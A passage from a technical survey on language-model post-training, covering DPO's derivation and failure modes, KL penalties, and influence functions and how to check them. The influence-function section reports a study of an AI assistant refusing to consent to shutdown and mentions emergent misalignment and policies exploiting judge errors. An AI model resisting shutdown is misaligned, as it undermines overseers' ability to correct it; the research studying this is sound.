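Asynchronous training is an exception. It generates answers and updates the weights at the same time, so the answers come from an older version of the policy. These runs were unstable without a penalty, but adding K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized them. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets of the reference policy can also close the gap.

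Some researchers omit the penalty with learned rewards too. Liu and colleagues did so by default because they saw no benefit from the penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the single learned reward with a range of plausible rewards around it. Their method minimizes the policy's worst shortfall, across that range, from the best policy for the same reward. It has no explicit KL penalty and uses the KL divergence only to measure how far the policy has drifted. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

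There is one reason to keep a KL penalty even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Without the penalty (β = 0), every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that gives the same solution each time. With it (β > 0), the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore calls the penalty a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy.

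The reward also covers only the training tasks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective doesn't refer to the original model, so it doesn't penalize the policy for losing other abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses feedback on whether answers are correct to decide where to apply the penalty, instead of penalizing every change to the policy.

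## Does direct preference optimization solve the problem it was derived from?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the Bradley-Terry loss and the KL penalty in one loss on the comparisons, which replaces the two stages of fitting a reward model and training the language model against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived this loss and showed that, under certain conditions, it leads to the same policy as the two-stage method. One condition is that the policy can be any distribution over answers, which is false for every real network.

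### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with the data condition, which requires people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward r.

The next step uses the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. This formula sets the probability of each answer separately. A network can match it for every reward only if its policy class contains every distribution over answers, so this step relies on the class condition. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that even deriving the DPO loss requires a policy class that contains π*.

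Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so it is far too expensive to compute for a language model. But it is the same for both answers to a question, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels:

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)).

For example, suppose β = 0.5 and the reference policy gives two answers equal probability. If the best policy makes the first answer 7.4 times as likely as the second, the reward gap between them must be 1.

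The last step puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and replaces π* with the policy π that developers are training. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

The policy's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). Training recovers π* if it reaches the exact minimum of the loss (the optimization condition) and the comparisons cover the answers that matter.

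Coverage matters because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives the winner and the loser 10 percent each. A policy that gives them 20 and 7.4 percent has the same loss as one that gives them 2 and 0.74 percent. The second policy gives the other 97 percent to answers nobody compared, and the loss doesn't depend on what those answers are.

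Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, apart from a constant for each question. But the network may not be able to represent that policy.

### Rewards that a network can't express

A language model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of questions and answers, so its policies can express only some implicit rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO projects the true reward onto this restricted set. It finds the implicit reward that minimizes

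Σ n(a, b) · KL(true choice probabilities ‖ implied choice probabilities),

where the sum runs over pairs of answers and n(a, b) is the number of times people compared a with b. Pukdee and colleagues found the same kind of weighted average for reward models when no Bradley-Terry scores fit people's choices. Here the choices can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the result still depends on which pairs people compared.

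In an example from the paper, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). The reference policy has θ = 0, so each answer has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 2. Raising θ moves probability from the best answer to the second best. No value of θ makes the worst answer the least likely.

The implicit rewards, up to a constant, are βθ, −βθ and 0. If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO sets βθ close to 1 to match the true gap between them. With β = 10, this gives θ = 0.1. The probability of the best answer falls from 33.3 to 30.1 percent, while the probability of the second best rises to 36.7 percent. The average reward falls to about 1.97. This happens even with unlimited data, no labeling mistakes and perfect optimization.

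The table shows how the result depends on the comparisons when β = 10.

| Training | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, almost all comparisons between first and third answers | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.04 | 2.01 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between first and second answers | −0.05 | 2.02 |
| Two stages, with the correct reward | −0.05 | 2.02 |

DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once people compare the first and third answers more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Two-stage training with a correct reward can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, because the reference policy is always an option and has a KL penalty of zero.

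The harmful case requires an unusual dataset. If developers sampled both answers from the reference policy, as the original method recommends, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy. More generally, DPO's projection is nearly the same as the two-stage solution when developers sample pairs this way, reward gaps are small, and β is large. But developers often reuse public datasets, which can contain any mix of pairs.

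Sampling from the reference policy doesn't solve the problem completely. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO can still do worse than two-stage training when the policy class is too small. It also gives a case where sampling new pairs from the current policy doesn't close the gap.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds a learned correction to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. The corrections may change only the parts of the reward that do not affect the two-stage solution when β is large. In the example, the first two answers must therefore have the same correction. The policy alone must then account for the gap of −1 between them, so 2βθ = −1 and θ = −0.05. This works for any mix of comparisons that includes some between the first two answers.

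Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten possible answers per question. Training on UltraFeedback raised its score to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in both. The gap was smaller when the model was trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, with scores of 46.6 percent for DPO and 52.0 percent for AuxDPO.

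It is less clear that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. When every weight in a large network is trainable, the weights far outnumber the answers in the dataset, and the exact constraint may allow no correction except zero. For large models, the researchers enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and keep the corrections from shrinking to zero. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, which makes the policy class much smaller. Those results support the theory better.

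### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the answers people preferred. The loss still falls because the probability of the rejected answers falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a clear case of DPO making preferred answers less likely. When GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 passes through the data, the average log probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, which makes a typical preferred answer about 10^26 times less likely. The average for rejected answers fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9. So much training on so few pairs is unusual, but the average for preferred answers had already fallen by 33 after 100 passes. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern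 in a model that handles both images and text, where the implicit reward of preferred answers rose briefly at the start of DPO training and then declined.

Whether displacement matters depends on which answers gain the probability. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes", so the change was harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became much more likely.

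The geometry of the last layer, where each word's score depends on its output vector, helps explain this result. In a simplified version with one dimension, a word's score is the activation times its output vector, which is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training has to increase the activation, which also raises "Yes" relative to both. If the activation goes from −1 to 1, "No" goes from about a third as likely as "Never" to almost three times as likely. But the probability of "No" falls from 26 to 11 percent, while that of "Yes" rises from 4 to 84 percent.

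Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is stronger when the two answers have similar internal representations. As a result, safety training meant only to teach models to refuse harmful requests can make them refuse less often. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to such requests from models that already refused most of them, and labeled refusals as better. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT.

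The researchers used their theory to derive a similarity score for pairs of answers. The score predicted which data caused displacement, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer's own probability also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

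Displacement can also be desirable. Viano and colleagues point out that if both answers are bad, it makes sense to lower the probability of both, but a comparison alone doesn't show whether both are bad. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general training, where DPO has improved many models.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the DPO loss by replacing the KL divergence used to derive it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) instead uses difficult preference pairs for supervised training, and reports better results than two methods that modify the DPO loss.

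### Does a low loss guarantee the right ranking?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that coming close to the lowest preference loss in a restricted family of models does not guarantee that a model ranks answers correctly. The proof assumes that, for every positive ε, however small, there is some pair of answers whose scores no model in the family can separate by more than ε. They argue that neural networks meet this condition because their outputs vary continuously, so near-synonyms get similar scores.

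Suppose everyone prefers the first of two near-synonyms, and no model in the family can separate their scores by more than 0.01. With β = 1, the lowest possible loss is about 0.688. A model that scores the second above the first by 0.01 has a loss of about 0.698, only 0.01 more, but gets the comparison wrong every time. Any bound on the error rate that holds for all datasets must therefore allow 100 percent error even when the excess loss is tiny.

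The paper's abstract goes further and states that minimizing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is incorrect, because each misranked comparison adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. A loss near zero therefore means few ranking errors, and an average loss of 0.01 allows an error rate of at most 1.4 percent. The theorem concerns how far a model's loss is from the lowest loss its model family can reach, which is far from zero in the example. When judges disagree, the lowest possible loss may also be well above zero in practice, and developers don't know how close their model's loss is to it.

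The negative theorem also assumes a limit on how far apart the family's scores can be. Another theorem in the paper drops this limit. It assumes a finite list of comparisons with consistent labels, and a family that can rank all of them correctly and multiply its scores by any positive number. A low enough loss then guarantees a perfect ranking of the list, but not of new answers. Labels in real preference data are often inconsistent.

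Mohri and Zhong propose changing the loss so that the winner's score must exceed the loser's by a margin γ. Their bound for this loss contains an extra term for the family's inability to reach the margin. For the near-synonyms above, with γ = 0.7, that term is about 0.99, so the bound still permits almost any error rate. A stronger guarantee applies to families that always keep scores at least γ apart, but Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that a continuous network can't do this if its preferences change from one question to another.

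The practical method, structure-aware DPO, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two answers, so near-synonyms need almost no separation. On UltraFeedback, a Llama-3-8B model trained this way ranked 79.0 percent of clearly different pairs correctly, compared with 76.6 percent for DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth, it scored 70.0 percent, compared with 59.0 percent for DPO. Another model trained with this method beat its DPO counterpart 58.5 percent of the time on 200 prompts, according to an automated judge. These results support using different margins for different pairs, even though the theory doesn't guarantee them.

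Viano and colleagues also shift the loss by a different amount for each pair, but base the shift on ratings of the answers. When the winner's rating is much higher, the loss requires a larger gap in implicit reward. Their bound for DPO grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and accurate ratings remove that exponential factor. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their method had the highest average win rate of the methods they compared.

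### Comparisons with two-stage training

DPO's main advantage is its low cost. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate answers during training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a full training run of about 40 minutes on eight H100 chips. The savings are larger for agents that carry out long tasks, because each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026), a research agent, was trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of previously generated attempts to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning.

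This saving didn't reduce quality in the first tests. Rafailov and colleagues used models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning with PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

The theory doesn't always favor two stages either. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under unlimited data and perfect optimization.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class doesn't contain it |
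|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class doesn't contain it | Two stages at least as good | Either can be better |

The example by Gopalan and colleagues belongs in the lower left cell, because it assumes that two-stage training learns the reward perfectly. The upper right cell can apply when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known case in which the reward model has 6 billion parameters and the policy has 175 billion. If both classes are too small in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and DPO with new samples can beat both.

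Two-stage training can have another advantage when data is limited. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model restricted to k features has an error of about k log d / n. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. If developers replace the search for the right k features with a convex surrogate, the L1 penalty, the error bound rises to about √(k log d / n), or 0.08, which eliminates most of the guaranteed advantage at this sample size.

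Fresh samples help in many experiments. In iterative DPO, developers fit a preference model to existing comparisons, have the current policy write several answers to each question, and apply the DPO loss to the answers the preference model ranks best and worst. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset. But iterative DPO brings back a separate model for judging answers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and the policy may exploit that model's mistakes.

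Fresh samples don't always help. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compared GRPO, which uses fresh samples, with a version of DPO that builds pairs from groups of stored answers. GRPO showed signs of instability when the reward combined several components, but the difference between the two methods disappeared with a single reward.

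*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, with about 240 training runs that used the same code and the same family of Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the percentage of grade-school math problems that models of two sizes solved. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adjusts for answer length.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
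| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 58.0 | Not tested |

Online reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points at the smaller size, but it had no KL penalty and the task involved no human preferences. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of fresh samples than for two-stage training on human comparisons. The ranking of the other methods reversed at 7 billion parameters, so results from small models are a poor guide to which method will work best on large ones.

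Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters and found none significantly better. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but with five runs each and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the test could have missed real improvements of that size. The choice of method mattered mostly on the task used for training. Five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on the grade-school problems, but by only 0.54 points on a harder set of math problems.

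## Which checks show that a condition has failed, and which one?

When DPO does worse than two-stage training, the final score doesn't show whether the policy class is too small, the comparisons cover the wrong pairs, or training stopped too early. Researchers have separated causes of failure most thoroughly for influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if its developers left out one training example and retrained it.

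### The influence formula

Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too much compute, so influence functions replace retraining with a calculation based on a quadratic approximation of the loss around the trained weights.

Let J(θ) be the average loss on N training examples for a model with weights θ, and let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on one example z. Giving z less weight changes the objective to J(θ) − εℓ(z, θ), and ε = 1/N removes z completely. At the minimum of the new objective, the slope is zero:

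∇J(θ) − ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε = ∇ℓ(z, θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by 1/N gives the change in the weights. For a test example t, it follows that

change in loss on t ≈ (1/N) ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Suppose a model fits a single number to the data 1, 2 and 6 by least squares. It learns the mean, 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower this to 2, but the correct answer is 1.5. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 data points the predicted change is only 0.1 percent too small.

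The derivation requires that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, so that H has an inverse and the minimum is unique. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets both requirements. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reported a close match between predicted and actual changes for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits.

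Alignment researchers use influence functions because a model's output alone often doesn't show whether the model is repeating its training text or generalizing from it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal, but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential texts included a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

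The method can also help select data. Training on narrow sets of bad advice can make a model misbehave more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on examples with high influence scores led to more misalignment than training on low-scoring examples. The researchers could not work out what made the high-scoring examples more harmful.

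### Disagreement with retraining

Deep networks violate both requirements. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, removed single training examples, trained the network further without them, and compared the results with the influence estimates. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, it was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, which is much deeper. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

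These low correlations don't prove the estimates were wrong. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken, and that detecting the effect of one example takes many training runs.

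A comparison can also fail because the procedure itself is flawed. To check for this, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, first applied the usual procedures to models that meet the convexity assumptions. If a comparison fails even on those models, its failure on deep networks doesn't show that the networks are the problem.

### Five sources of the gap

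*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) went from true retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time and measuring how much each change altered the network's outputs.

The warm-start gap arises because retraining begins with the original random weights, while influence functions approximate further training from the current ones, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) compares to fine-tuning. Suppose a model with weights w₁ and w₂ has two training examples, one requiring w₁ + w₂ = 2 and the other w₁ = 2. It learns (2, 0). If developers remove the second example and continue training from (2, 0), the weights stay the same because they still fit the first example. If they start again from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). The prediction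 for the removed example then falls from 2 to 1, but that example's estimated influence is zero.

The proximity gap comes from damping. A deep network's Hessian may have no inverse, so programs add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the current weights. In a direction with curvature h, damping multiplies the estimated movement by h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.001, this factor is 0.99 for a curvature of 0.1 but only 0.01 for a curvature of 0.00001.

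The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Further training then changes the model even if nobody removes an example, as it did on ImageNet. Bae and colleagues consider this change a nuisance because researchers can learn nothing from it about the removed example.

Linearization error comes from assuming that the weights keep moving in a straight line as ε grows to 1/N, which is why the least-squares example gave 2 instead of 1.5. Solver error comes from approximating the product with H⁻¹, because the Hessian of a large network is too big to store.

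The table shows the average change in the outputs at each step. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the models' outputs have different scales.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
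| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Even for the transformer, linearization and solver error make up only about 5 percent of the row's total. The warm-start and non-convergence gaps are failures of the optimization condition, because the theorem assumes that there is a single minimum and that training reaches it. The proximity gap is a side effect of compensating for the missing convexity. Linearization error resembles a failure of the transfer condition, since the approximation is exact only for tiny changes and researchers use it for a larger one. The formula doesn't depend on how the data arose or whether the model can represent the truth, so the data and class conditions don't apply.

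### A different, well-defined quantity

The first three steps lead to an objective that Bae and colleagues use to define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Its value is the set of weights that minimizes

(average departure from current predictions) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ are the current weights. It measures what happens when the model forgets one example while otherwise keeping its predictions and weights nearly the same.

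Influence functions approximate the PBRF well. Across five networks trained on digits, their estimates of the change in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. The rank correlations with the PBRF were less consistent, and one was only 0.52.

Whether this helps depends on what a researcher wants to know. When Bae and colleagues gave 10 percent of the digits random labels, they found more than 80 percent of the wrong labels by inspecting the 20 percent of examples with the highest scores. But a developer who wants to know whether deleting certain texts would stop a model from resisting shutdown needs the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates only against the PBRF and expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training.

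The decomposition also shows that a perfect solver would have closed almost none of the gap in these networks. Solver error may matter more in large models, which need cruder approximations of the Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) found that better approximations consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task.

### Exact influence through training

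Since 2025, researchers have weakened the theory's assumptions and changed the method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived influence functions without assuming convexity, by differentiating the final parameters with respect to one example's weight through every step of training. Under their assumptions, this derivative approaches the influence formula as training continues, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression network, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. The theorem allows the loss to have many minima but still requires training to converge to one of them.

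Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through the training run. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so retraining has only one possible result. Together, these choices remove every source of error in the decomposition except linearization. When they deleted random sets of 1 percent of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions got worse when they deleted 20 percent of the data, as expected from a linear approximation. These results strongly support the diagnosis by Bae and colleagues, because correcting the mismatched question closed most of the gap between predicted and actual losses.

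Explaining each output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this compute by estimating many influences from a small number of measurements. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't.

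Long training runs can also make the scores overflow. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step as the calculation moved back through 30,518 steps. It grew by a factor of more than 10^50 overall, and 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Each run had only 12 retraining tests, too few to distinguish a weak correlation from none.

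Stretches of 100 steps worked much better, with a typical correlation between 0.86 and 0.99 in a model with 152 million parameters. But rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with another random seed, where the correlation was at most 0.09. So even an accurate score may describe one training run rather than the general effect of the text.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the distinction between answering a different question and approximating the answer badly. They used a strictly convex model, whose influences they could compute very accurately. The ranking of examples still changed when they measured a raw output score instead of the loss, or increased an example's weight instead of removing it. Two exact methods can therefore disagree because they answer different questions. Even for a fixed question, approximation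 error grew with the size of the change.

### Six kinds of check

Checks for other surrogates differ in which explanations they can tell apart. A check gives false comfort when its result is good despite a real problem, and a false alarm when its result is bad but there is no problem.

| Check | What it tests | Possible false comfort | Possible false alarm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a known answer | Class and optimization conditions | Real data differ from the planted data | The planted problem is harder than the real one | Building and training on artificial data |
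| Replace learned parts with random ones | No condition directly, only whether a score depends on learning | A wrong solution can still beat a random one | Random parts can preserve useful information | A training run for each baseline |
| Test an assumption on the data | Data condition | Too little data to reveal a violation | Large samples reveal harmless violations | Often repeated measurements |
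| Measure the target as optimization grows | Mainly the transfer condition | The substitute for the target shares the proxy's errors | The substitute is wrong about unusual outputs | A better judge and many outputs |
| Intervene on the network | No condition directly, only whether the network can use what the surrogate found | The change acts through an unusual route | A second copy of the information hides the effect | Little computation, but a precise prediction |
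| Decompose the error | Whichever conditions the steps separate | Small models behave differently from large ones | A large gap is irrelevant to the user's question | Computing the target many times |

Planting a known answer in the data, as in tests of sparse autoencoders with known features, makes the data condition true by construction. If training misses that answer, the researcher can compare the surrogate loss at the planted answer with the loss that training reached, which takes almost no computation after training. A lower loss at the planted answer means that training didn't minimize the surrogate, so the optimization condition failed. A higher loss means that the surrogate favors a wrong answer, and better training would not help. If the model can't represent the planted answer, the class condition failed.

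Researchers can also build a test with a known answer from natural data by controlling which training sentences contain a property. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) split a corpus into sentences with and without a certain grammatical construction or fact. They trained one model on the full corpus and another without the selected sentences, to confirm that the property came from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. This isn't necessarily an error because, as Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge, a model may learn a property by combining other examples, in which case no set of sentences is the complete right answer.

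Some baselines test the measurement method itself, such as frozen random decoders for sparse autoencoders and control tasks for linear probes. Researchers who find a poor score should run such a baseline before looking for the failed condition, because the score may not depend on that condition.

A direct test is the most specific check on the data condition, but it often needs data that nobody has collected. In the earlier example, the Bradley-Terry model predicted that 84 percent of people would prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75 percent, a researcher who already knows the other two percentages exactly would still need about 130 votes on A and C to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Preference datasets usually have between one and five votes per pair. With a million votes, the test would detect deviations of a fraction of a percentage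 point, which might never change which of two answers ranks higher.

A gold-reward curve that rises and then falls shows that a condition has failed but doesn't fully identify which one, because a reward model that was wrong from the start can produce the same curve as one that fails on unfamiliar answers. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers and refitting the reward model would help distinguish these cases. If the refitted model ranks the new answers correctly, the transfer condition probably failed. If it still ranks them wrongly despite plenty of data, the data condition or the class condition is more likely to have failed.

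Interventions, such as erasing a direction or patching activations, test the conclusion a researcher wants to draw from a surrogate. For training data, the equivalent is to delete examples and retrain, which can reveal effects that are not visible in individual scores. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, worked arithmetic examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks of text, so their average score was close to zero. Yet a model trained further without any of them solved none of 200 test problems, while a model trained without the same number of random blocks solved 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the format.

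Decomposition gives the most detail, but researchers must be able to compute the target, at least in small models. For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 examples, one at a time, and ran five versions of training for each. This took as many passes through the data as training the original network 70 times. The sizes of the gaps depend on the order of the steps and on how researchers measure a change. The table above uses outputs on the training data, so it doesn't show how much each source affects a particular prediction.

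### Limits that the checks share

Most of these checks replace an unknown truth with something a researcher built, and they inherit the assumptions built into it. Planted features are sums of fixed directions because the researcher made them that way, so recovering them doesn't show that a real network has such features. A gold reward model is also a learned model, and training can produce policies whose answers both the gold model and the proxy overrate. If the gold model supplies all the training labels, they come from a single scale of quality, so the experiment can't reveal problems caused by disagreement between judges. Retraining is closer to the truth, but a single retrained model is only one sample from many possible results.

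A failed condition also doesn't prove a bad outcome, because the theorems give sufficient conditions, and a surrogate may still work without them. Influence functions assume strict convexity. Weight decay brings a network closer to it, and generally improved the estimates on digits. But in one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Basu and colleagues, removing weight decay raised the estimates' rank correlation with retraining from 0.63 to 0.73 for VGG13 and from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet18, the opposite of what one would expect from the convexity condition alone.
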